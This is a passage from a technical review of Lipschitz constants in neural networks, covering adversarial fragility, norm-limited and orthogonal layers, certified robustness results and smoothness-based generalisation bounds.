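*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives an earlier proof for convolutional networks, with no restriction on width. Daniely and Mehalel say that its perturbations are larger than necessary and that it gives no method for finding them.

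Most of these proofs have to limit depth because a random ReLU network can be nearly constant when its depth grows as a power of d, as Bartlett and colleagues showed. An attacker then has no other answer to make the network give. If such a network is also wide enough for the bound of Dirksen and colleagues, its Lipschitz constant is still at least of order √d, so it can be steep only over distances too short for its output to change much.

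This theory's main omission is training. A random network's score is small because its gradient points in a direction unrelated to the image. Training can align the gradient with the image, which raises the margin without raising the slope. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Geuchen and colleagues cite a proof that adversarial examples persist under "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their random starting values.

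### Fitting noisy labels

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, that a model with few parameters has to be steep if it fits noisy labels. With n training examples, d inputs and p parameters, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√( n · d / p ).

Bubeck and other co-authors had earlier conjectured this for networks with one hidden layer. The proof compares the number of functions a model can express with the chance that a given one fits the noise. Suppose the inputs are random with length about 1, and each label is set to 1 or −1 by a coin flip.

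1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. In high dimensions, its values at random inputs cluster around their average, with a spread of at most about L/√d.
2. To fit the labels, the function must be higher where the label is 1 and lower where it is −1. Averaged over n examples, a chance agreement of this kind has a spread of about L/√(nd). The probability that it reaches a fixed level is therefore about e^(−nd/L²).
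3. A model with p parameters of limited precision can express about e^p functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
4. For one of them to fit, e^p times e^(−nd/L²) must be at least about 1. This gives L² ≥ nd/p.

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. Dropping constants, the bound is 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters, 6.9 for one with a million, and 1 for one with 47 million. The training set contains about 47 million pixel values, so a model with that many parameters could store every image and answer by comparing distances. This doesn't require a steep function because random points in high dimensions are far apart.

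These constants are for inputs of length about 1. An MNIST digit with pixels between 0 and 1 has a length of about 9, so the bound of 28 becomes about 3 in pixel units.

The theorem has several conditions. The inputs must come from a distribution on which smooth functions cluster as in step 1, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions. The parameters must not be extremely large, and the network's output must not be extremely sensitive to them, because otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could encode every label. The labels must also contain noise, and the bound weakens as the noise shrinks, so it is weak for a nearly clean dataset such as MNIST. MNIST images also probably vary in far fewer than 784 independent directions. If the effective number were 20, a model would need only 1.2 million parameters to bring the bound down to 1.

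Bubeck and Sellke's theorem requires the training error to be below the noise level by a fixed amount. Dirksen et al. and Geuchen et al. both describe it as requiring an exact fit to the training data, which is a stronger condition. The bound doesn't apply to a model that fits none of the noise. Dirksen et al. also note that the theorem covers only Euclidean distance.

The theorem gives a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that large models are smooth. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli proved in 2023 that random-feature models, in which the hidden weights stay random and training adjusts only the last layer, remain fragile however many parameters they have. They also showed that another simplified model, the neural tangent kernel, becomes robust at about the size implied by the bound for even activation functions, those with ψ(−t) = ψ(t).

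In low dimensions, noise makes a model steep for a simpler reason, however many parameters the model has. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, note that a function fitting labels of 1 and −1 exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2 divided by the smallest distance between points with different labels. For 60,000 random points in a unit square with random labels, that distance is about 0.00002, so the constant must be at least about 100,000. In a unit cube with 784 dimensions, the closest points would be about 10 apart, and a constant of about 0.2 would be enough.

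Hong and colleagues avoid this steepness by averaging out the noise before fitting. They split the data in two and give each point in the first part the average label of nearby points in the second. They then fit a function to these averages, keeping its Lipschitz constant at or below a number L chosen in advance. If L is at least the true function's constant, the fitted function approaches the true one everywhere as the sample grows. For inputs in a cube, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, a ReLU network can compute the fitted function exactly. A ReLU network fitted to noisy labels therefore doesn't have to be steep. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. At an accuracy of 0.1, each extra dimension requires about ten times as many.

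### Solutions that gradient descent finds

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks can represent functions that resist adversarial perturbations, but that ordinary training doesn't require them to. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved a stronger result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, showing that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. According to Montanari and Wu's summary, the result assumes that there are at most about √d training examples and that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a network that classifies them all correctly.

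These networks are steep because gradient flow is biased towards large margins. Once such a network classifies all the training data correctly, gradient flow tends towards networks whose margin is large for the size of their weights. In a linear classifier, small weights mean a small slope, but with a hidden layer, the network with the smallest weights for a given margin may not have the smallest slope.

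A small calculation shows how. Take 28 training images with 784 pixels, half in each class. Suppose that each has length √784 = 28 and that they are all perpendicular to each other. One network that fits them has two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, u·x) − max(0, v·x).

Here u is the sum of the images in the first class divided by 784, and v is the same for the second class. The score is 1 at every image of the first class and −1 at every image of the second. Another network has one neuron for each image x_i,

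max(0, 2x_i·x / 784 − 1),

and adds or subtracts its output according to the class. This network gives the same scores at the training images, because each neuron is on only near its own image.

| Network | Total weight | Distance within which the answer cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared neurons | 0.27 | 5.3 |
| One neuron per image | 2.0 | at least 14 |

The total weight is the sum, over all neurons, of the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector times its outgoing weight, leaving out biases. The shared neurons need about a seventh of the weight, so a tendency towards small weights favours them. But with shared neurons, an attacker can subtract a little of every image in the first class and add a little of every image in the second. Each change lowers the score, and together they flip the classification at a distance of 5.3, although the images are 40 apart.

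The theorem covers only about 28 images for MNIST's 784 pixels, far fewer than the dataset's 60,000, and about 388 for AlexNet's input. Real images are also far from perpendicular, since their pixel values are never negative. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find a fragile solution even when a robust one exists, but it doesn't establish how much of the steepness of a large trained network comes from this.

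Tanay and Griffin propose a different way for training to go wrong, which they call boundary tilting. Suppose the data have two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always very close to 0. The classifier with weights (1, 0) is correct, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from the data. The classifier with weights (1, 10) gives almost the same scores on the data, because the second coordinate contributes almost nothing. But its slope is about 10, and its boundary is only about 0.1 from the data. Tilting the boundary further along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make the slope very large without affecting accuracy.

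In experiments with linear support vector machines, strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, kept the boundary close to the one halfway between the class averages. With weak regularisation, the boundary tilted and the adversarial perturbations became much shorter. The mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it does not show how far the boundaries of deep networks tilt.

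Tilting can make a classifier more accurate. Ilyas and co-authors argued in 2019 that data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. In the example, suppose the second coordinate were 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the first sometimes indicated the wrong class. A classifier would gain accuracy by giving the second coordinate a large weight, but this would also make it steep. The handwritten 3s and 7s seem to be partly like this. Tanay and Griffin note that weaker regularisation would have brought the error below 2.7%, so some of the directions that made the classifier fragile also helped it to recognise new digits.

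## Experiments that limit the Lipschitz constant in training

If steepness makes networks fragile, training a network to be less steep should make it harder to fool. Szegedy and colleagues proposed doing this in 2013 by penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound during training, but as Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues note in *Parseval Networks* (2017), they gave no algorithm or experiment. Researchers have since tried many versions. Networks that keep their Lipschitz constant under a strict limit and also learn large margins are provably robust to small changes in their input, but penalties on the layer norms alone have often failed to help.

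### Penalising, scaling and capping

A penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the quantity to be limited. It competes with the classification loss, so training may end with the limit still exceeded. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) used a penalty meant to keep the slope between an image and a slightly noisy copy at or below 0.032, measured in the network's internal representation. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded this limit. The average slope on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, and the steepest must be higher, since random noise rarely points in a steep direction. A penalty 100 times heavier cost the network 46 points of accuracy on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and 11 points on CIFAR-10, but less than half a point on MNIST.

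Other methods change the weights directly. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and co-authors introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by its norm. This scales all the singular values by the same factor. Capping lowers only the singular values above a limit, and orthogonalisation sets all of them to 1. The matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other has singular values 3 and 1/2. Spectral normalisation changes these to 1 and 1/6, capping at 1 changes them to 1 and 1/2, and orthogonalisation changes both to 1.

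| Method | Singular value 3 becomes | Singular value 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 0.17 |
| Capping at 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1 | 1 |

Miyato and co-authors limited convolutional layers using the norm of the flattened kernel. Liang and Huang (2021) point out in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* that this is not the layer's true norm, so the layer can still exceed the limit.

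Parseval networks move towards orthogonal matrices. After every ordinary update of the weights, Cisse and colleagues apply a second one:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values slightly above it. With β = 1/2, repeated steps take 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a known algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix, and that one should first rescale W to a norm of at most 1. Otherwise a singular value of 3 would become −9. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 and only one step per update in their CIFAR experiments, so their matrices were nearly orthogonal but the norms had no strict limit.

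For a convolution, Cisse and colleagues orthogonalise the flattened kernel and then divide it by the square root of the number of positions it covers. This keeps the norm at or below 1, but the limit is stricter than necessary. For example, the kernel (1, 1, −1) becomes (1, 1, −1)/3, whose true norm is 0.75. A residual block adds its input to the output of its computed part, which can double the constant even if the computed part has a constant of 1. Parseval networks therefore replace the sum with a weighted average.

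The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the columns give the length of its single step as a fraction of the image's length.

| Training | No attack | 1/316 | 1/100 | 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 90.2% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval, without weighted averages | 95.8% | 91.9% | 78.8% | 61.4% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
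| Adversarial | 95.5% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval and adversarial | 96.1% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

Parseval training helped more than adversarial training against the shortest perturbations. Against the longest, it raised accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 18 for adversarial training. Orthogonality without the weighted averages lowered accuracy against these perturbations by 6 points. A single-step attack is weak, so all these figures are optimistic, especially those for adversarial training, because those networks were trained on single-step attacks.

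### Orthogonal layers

A strictly orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so misalignment between neighbouring matrices cannot make the product bound loose. Any looseness comes from the nonlinear functions.

One way to keep a matrix orthogonal is to compute it from another matrix that training can change freely. Take B = W − Wᵀ, so that transposing B reverses its sign. Both the matrix exponential of B and the Cayley transform,

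(I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹,

are then orthogonal. In two dimensions B contains a single free number b. The exponential rotates the plane by an angle b (in radians), while the Cayley transform rotates it by 2 arctan(b/2). However large b is, the second angle stays below 180°. Luo and colleagues state the general form of this gap, that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some direction.

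For convolutions, one can apply either method to the small matrix at each frequency, but this requires Fourier transforms in every layer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a one-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image. Any other kernel amplifies some frequencies more than others, as (1, 1, −1) does.

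LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. During training, each update multiplies a matrix by a rotation close to the identity, so the matrix stays orthogonal. Because the rotation is small, Hu and colleagues can approximate it with the first few terms of a series. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

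### What ReLU loses under a norm limit

ReLU discards part of the signal, and a network whose layers all have norm at most 1 cannot amplify what remains. With one hidden layer, for example, such a network cannot represent |x|. Let w_i and v_i be the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden neuron i. Far to the right of 0, the network's slope is the sum of v_i w_i over the neurons with positive w_i. Far to the left, its slope is minus the sum of v_i |w_i| over the neurons with negative w_i. For |x|, both sums must be 1, for a total of 2. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most the product of the two layers' norms, which is at most 1. The largest multiple of |x| that the network can represent is therefore |x|/2.

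Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort in 2019 to avoid this loss. It divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group, without discarding any numbers. Two layers of norm 1 with GroupSort between them can compute |x|. The first layer sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting puts the larger number first, giving (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

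Anil and co-authors proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function without exceeding that function's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof measures distance by the largest change in any one input, and that the result doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance.

ReLU works well enough if the network has the right skip connections. Consider the layer

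x − τWᵀ max(0, Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/||W||².

On each linear piece, the layer's matrix of derivatives is I − τWᵀDW, where D marks which ReLUs are on. This matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 max(0, x), which equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and co-authors that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The loss of expressive power therefore comes from combining ReLU with norm-limited layers in a plain chain.

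### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Rescaling the scores does not change any certified radius, so a small Lipschitz constant does not help without a large margin, and training must also reward large margins. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 · ε to certify a radius ε, and a common loss penalises every image whose margin is smaller than this.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, more than three times that distance. This radius requires a margin of only 0.34, about a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

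Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a search finds no perturbation that changes the answer. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, as *LiST* (2026) explains.

The table shows results that Hu and colleagues report for Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. BRONet is a 2025 network with orthogonal layers by Lai and co-authors, and LiResNet is an earlier network. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model. The smaller radius, 0.14 (36/255), equals a change of 36 steps out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel.

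| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 0.14 | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
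| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt comes within three points of the 95.6% accuracy that Cisse and colleagues reached with an ordinary network. But LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows, to 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, the best accuracy is 57.0%, slightly below the roughly 59% that AlexNet reached in 2012 without a Lipschitz limit.

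Hu and colleagues claim a 3% improvement over earlier work at the smaller ImageNet radius. The claim holds against networks trained without artificial images and against LiResNet++, which was trained with them. Against the version of BRONet trained with artificial images, their network gains only half a point, though it has over 20 times as many parameters. The gain at radius 1 is much clearer. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at that radius from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling its depth from 32 to 64 layers added less than a point.

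More parameters don't always help when the dataset is small. Without artificial images in the training data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

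Adversarial training, which gives no guarantee, still has the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues report 74% for a network trained on 300 million artificial images, but they do not state the size of the attack, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the certified accuracies. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz-limited networks.

Randomised smoothing limits the constant without restricting the weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets a certain class, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. As a function of the image, z has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is. With σ = 0.5 and two classes that get 90% and 10% of the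 votes, the certified radius is 0.64. Averaging over the noise removes steepness at distances much shorter than σ. Each certificate requires many runs of the network and holds only with high probability, because the method estimates p from a sample.

Certificates also depend on the program that computes them. Brau and colleagues recount that Tobler and co-authors found exploitable flaws in GloRo, a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but a search found adversarial examples within that distance for many of them. LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its guarantee depends on how closely the stored matrices remain orthogonal.

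### When limiting layer norms did not help

Liang and Huang trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 with penalties or caps on the layer norms. They attacked the networks with a strong set of search methods that could change each colour value by one step out of 255. The table gives accuracy without and with the attack for networks trained with no limit, with the strongest weight decay they tried, and with a cap of 1.5 on every singular value.

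| Network | No limit | Strong weight decay | Singular values capped at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4% / 60.2% | 91.6% / 56.3% | 90.0% / 54.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% / 37.0% | 94.3% / 28.2% | 94.2% / 43.2% |
| SENet-18 | 93.1% / 35.7% | 94.2% / 23.5% | 93.8% / 35.2% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8% / 34.8% | 93.6% / 23.7% | 93.0% / 29.0% |

Strong weight decay improved accuracy on ordinary images in all four networks but lowered it under attack, by up to 12 points. A new penalty on non-Euclidean layer norms, at its strongest setting, also lowered accuracy under attack in every network. Milder limits had mixed effects. Capping the singular values at 1.5 improved the ResNet's accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack. Against attacks of four or eight steps out of 255, the networks had little or no robustness under any of the limits.

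Liang and Huang also compared layer norms after ordinary training and after three kinds of adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had norms as large as the ordinary ones or larger, especially in the ResNet and the SENet.

These results are strong evidence against using layer norms as a measure of fragility, but weaker evidence about the steepness of the whole network. The ResNet, SENet and RegNet architectures normally apply batch normalisation after each convolution, which cancels any uniform scaling of the convolution's weights, so weight decay can shrink the norms without making the function less steep. The reported results also don't include the effect of the limits on the margins.

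Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. A simple example is

1000 · max(0, −1000 · max(0, 1000x)).

Each of the three layers has norm 1000, but the inner ReLU's output is never negative and the middle layer flips its sign, so the outer ReLU always receives zero or less and the network always outputs 0. There is also a proof that a network can be perfectly robust on the data and still have an arbitrarily large constant, provided that the classes are far enough apart, because the network only has to be steep somewhere far from the data.

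Their argument that a global limit reduces accuracy is less convincing. They note that no 1-Lipschitz function can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. This matters when a network has to predict the value of 1/x, but a classifier's scores can be scaled down to meet the limit without changing its answers. Limits reduce a classifier's accuracy when they restrict each layer separately, or when the classifier is also trained for a large certified radius.

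### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Liang and Huang tested one network with orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort, built by Li and co-authors in 2019. It had 72.2% accuracy on ordinary images but only 8.4% under an attack of eight steps per colour value, when the best adversarially trained networks reached 59.5%. This looks like a failure of the whole approach, but the attack is far larger than the usual certified radii. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of

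√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

This is 12 times the radius of 0.14 in the table of certified results, so a network whose certified guarantees all hold at 0.14 can still fail at 1.74.

We can compare the two kinds of network more directly when each colour value changes by at most one step. Such a change has a length of at most 55.4/255, so a certificate for 72/255 covers it. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained without artificial images, has a certified accuracy of 59.2% at 72/255, and no attack of one step per value can push its accuracy below that. The networks that Liang and Huang trained without any limit had accuracies between 34.8% and 60.2% under attack, and their best result with any penalty was 62.5%. A stronger attack could lower Liang and Huang's figures.

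The certified network therefore does much better under this attack than three of the four ordinary networks, and about as well as VGG-11. But it is about 9 to 12 points less accurate than those four on ordinary images. LipNeXt also differs in its architecture, size and loss, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the Lipschitz limit. It does show that strict limits can make a network robust, which layer penalties failed to do.

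Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, made a more closely matched comparison on CIFAR-10, between two fully connected networks that both classified about 45% of the images correctly. The product bound was 15.2 for one and 7,619 for the other. These bounds use root-mean-square distance. For a network with 3072 inputs and 10 outputs, the equivalent Euclidean bounds are about 0.87 and 435. As adversarial perturbations grew, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy. However, the two networks were also trained with different algorithms. Both were poor classifiers, so the result may not extend to better ones.

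### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues then limited the Lipschitz constants of transformers. Since standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant for unbounded inputs, they had to change the architecture as well as the weights. They capped the size of the token vectors at the input and divided the attention scores by the number of entries d instead of its square root. They also removed layer normalisation, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, and divided the GELU by its maximum slope, 1.1289.

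To cap the weights they relied on Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a known norm. Suppose each update adds at most η to a matrix's norm w, and weight decay first multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη. The norm stops growing when

w = w(1 − λη) + η,

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no matrix that starts below a norm of 10 can exceed it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same fact to bound a whole network by the product of its layers' limits. For ten layers with λ = 0.1, that product is 10 billion, so a strict limit on every layer can still leave the network's bound far too large to certify anything.

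Newhouse and colleagues also developed stricter caps, including one that lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to approximately that limit. For a transformer, their program first bounds the size of the token vectors in each layer, then uses these bounds to bound the slope of each block. It measures the distance between two inputs as the largest root-mean-square change in any one token vector.

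A small transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a well-known ordinary baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The limits cost far more in a transformer with 145 million parameters that predicts the next word fragment of internet text.

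| Cap on layer norms | Bound for the network | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (ordinary transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model's loss was 5.05, about the same as guessing among 156 equally likely fragments. The ordinary model's loss was 3.28, which is like guessing among 27. To match that loss, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound grow to 10^264 and train on four times as much text.

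The figure of 10^264 is an upper bound, not a measured slope. If the outputs differ by at most a few hundred, a slope that steep could last only over a distance of about 10^−262, far below the precision of any number format used in training. The bound therefore cannot describe the network's behaviour over any distance that matters. It also cannot usefully certify robustness, since a margin of 10 would give a radius of around 10^−263.

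Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the bound is loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the ordinary model. The network's activations are therefore far smaller than the worst case, but small activations do not rule out steep slopes, as the ramp function shows. Finding out how steep the transformer is would require searching for steep slopes directly.

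Similarly, the poor result with a bound of 10 doesn't prove that every transformer with a true constant of 10 predicts text badly, because the experiment limited the computed bound, and many networks with a small constant have a huge bound. The bound also depends on the scale of the final scores. Dividing them by 10^264 would lower the bound to 1 without changing the most likely fragment, at least in exact arithmetic, but it would make the predicted probabilities almost equal and the loss much worse.

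The caps made training more stable. With the same architecture changes but no caps on the weights, training diverged. An earlier design, LipsFormer, replaced transformer components with Lipschitz ones but did not limit the weights during training. In the comparison by Newhouse and colleagues, it reached 30.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 10^130. They add that the published LipsFormer code may have no finite bound, because it sets the small constant ε in a normalisation step to zero.

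Furuya and colleagues proved that their transformer, which is 1-Lipschitz in the token it processes, can approximate any single-output function that is also 1-Lipschitz in that token and Lipschitz in the surrounding tokens, on a bounded set of inputs. The number of tokens doesn't affect the guarantee. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that an optimiser with a Lipschitz constraint helped language models learn "impossible" languages, artificial ones whose rules no human language follows. This is evidence that limits can help training, but it doesn't measure robustness. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

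## Smoothness assumptions in generalisation theory

A network generalises if it does well on examples that it did not see in training. Smoothness in pixel space is too weak to explain on its own how image networks generalise, even if the networks were as smooth as their task allows. The oldest explanation of generalisation is that similar inputs have similar outputs, so a new input should get roughly the same output as a nearby training example. Luo and colleagues still list generalisation, along with robustness, among the properties that Lipschitz continuity governs.

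### Nearest neighbours and Lipschitz classifiers

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Its guarantee assumes that the labels are smooth, meaning that the probability of each class changes gradually from one input to the next, with Lipschitz constant L. With distances scaled so that the largest is 1, *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) gives the bound

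expected error ≤ 2 · (lowest possible error) + 4L / n^(1/(k+1)),

where n is the number of training examples. The number k is the doubling dimension: any ball can be covered by 2^k balls of half its radius. In ordinary space, k is proportional to the number of coordinates. The factor of 2 is there because the neighbour's label can be wrong as well as the new input's.

The last term shrinks very slowly when k is large. With L = 1, bringing it down to 0.1 takes 40^(k+1) examples, which is 64,000 for k = 2 and about 4 × 10^17 for k = 10.

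In 2004 von Luxburg and Bousquet extended the theory of large-margin classifiers to any space with a distance, which covers data without natural coordinates, such as sequences compared by edit distance. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) recounts their argument that the natural classifier is the smoothest function that fits the training data, which turns out to match the nearest-neighbour rule. Yang and colleagues constructed a classifier that shows why. It scores each class by the distance from the input to that class's nearest example, so it gives the nearest-neighbour answer, and its scores are no steeper than fitting the data requires.

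### Why the number of examples grows exponentially

Suppose a learner knows only that the correct label is the sign of a function with Lipschitz constant at most L, and that the function's absolute value is at least M at every likely input. We can count how many inputs such functions can label in every possible way. Until the learner has seen a good share of those inputs, it can't infer the labels of the rest from its examples.

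The count is simplest if the inputs fill a cube of side R in d dimensions and we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. The cube's diameter is then R. Place a grid of points in the cube, 2M/L apart, and give each point x_i any label y_i, either 1 or −1. The function

f(x) = the smallest value of M·y_i + L · (distance from x to x_i) over all i

has Lipschitz constant at most L. It also equals M·y_i at each grid point, because two labels differ by at most 2M and the points are at least 2M/L apart. The grid has

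(1 + LR / (2M))^d

points when LR/(2M) is a whole number. The number of examples needed therefore grows like the ratio of L × diameter to margin, raised to the power of the dimension.

When the ratio LR/M is 2, the grid points are the corners of the cube. If the inputs are 28 × 28 images with pixels between 0 and 1, the corners are the 2^784 (about 10^236) images in which every pixel is either black or white. If all these images were equally likely, a learner would have to be trained on about half of them to get its error down to 25%.

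Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST images of different classes are 0.737 apart in this distance, so a function that separates them needs a ratio of about 2.7 rather than 2. Any limit on L high enough to fit MNIST therefore also allows functions that label all 10^236 images arbitrarily, and 60,000 examples are too few to determine which of these functions is right. For CIFAR-10, where the closest classes are 0.212 apart, the same count gives 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147.

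In Euclidean distance, the corners of the cube are no longer all equally far apart, and a ratio of 2 allows very few points, but a ratio of 4 allows more than 10^44. By a standard result on error-correcting codes, one can choose that many black-and-white images such that any two differ in at least 196 pixels, which puts them at least 14 apart, half the cube's diameter of 28.

Choosing the set of functions more carefully does not help if it must still approximate every bounded L-Lipschitz function. Hong and colleagues proved that any set of L-Lipschitz functions that does this to accuracy ε can label on the order of (L/ε)^d points in every possible way. These are worst-case counts, and real images fill only a small part of the cube. But a theory that uses this fact must assume something about images beyond smoothness in pixel space.

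### How kernel methods avoid the exponent

Kernel methods generalise well in spaces with many dimensions, although they too favour smooth functions. A common one computes its score as

f(x) = Σ_i a_i · k(x_i, x), with k(x, y) = e^(−||x − y||² / (2σ²)),

so each training example x_i influences the score mainly within a distance of a few σ. Training penalises a norm N, given by N² = Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j). The norm also limits the slope, since

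|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ N · √(2 − 2k(x, y)) ≤ (N/σ) · ||x − y||.

The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most N/σ. A kernel classifier can still be steep if N is large or σ is small, which fits Biggio et al.'s finding that attackers could evade such classifiers.

*On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) states precisely how support vector machines relate to Lipschitz classifiers. Both must score at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. The classifier of von Luxburg and Bousquet is the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant that meets these conditions. The support vector machine instead minimises the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

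That replacement removes the exponent. One can write the score as a dot product w·φ(x), where w has length N and φ(x) is a vector of length 1 in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Suppose functions with norm at most N can give n inputs every possible labelling, with scores of at least M in size. For labels y_i, adding up the scores gives

w · Σ y_i φ(x_i) ≥ nM,

so the sum Σ y_i φ(x_i) has length at least nM/N. If we choose the labels by coin flips, the squared length of this sum is n on average. Hence (nM/N)² ≤ n, and n is at most (N/M)². With N = 2M, such functions can label at most 4 inputs in every possible way, whatever the number of pixels.

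Limiting N therefore leaves far fewer functions than limiting the slope does. According to *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026), the set of all Lipschitz functions is hard to learn even in standard infinite-dimensional spaces, and relying on the Lipschitz assumption alone works only for highly structured data, such as data with a low doubling dimension. So although kernel methods are smooth, their guarantees in many dimensions come from the norm. These guarantees become useless when the function fits arbitrary labels on inputs that are far apart, because N² then grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

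### Bounds based on robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divided the space of inputs and labels into K cells, chosen before seeing the data. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a new example falls into the same cell as a training example, the losses on the two differ by at most ε. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

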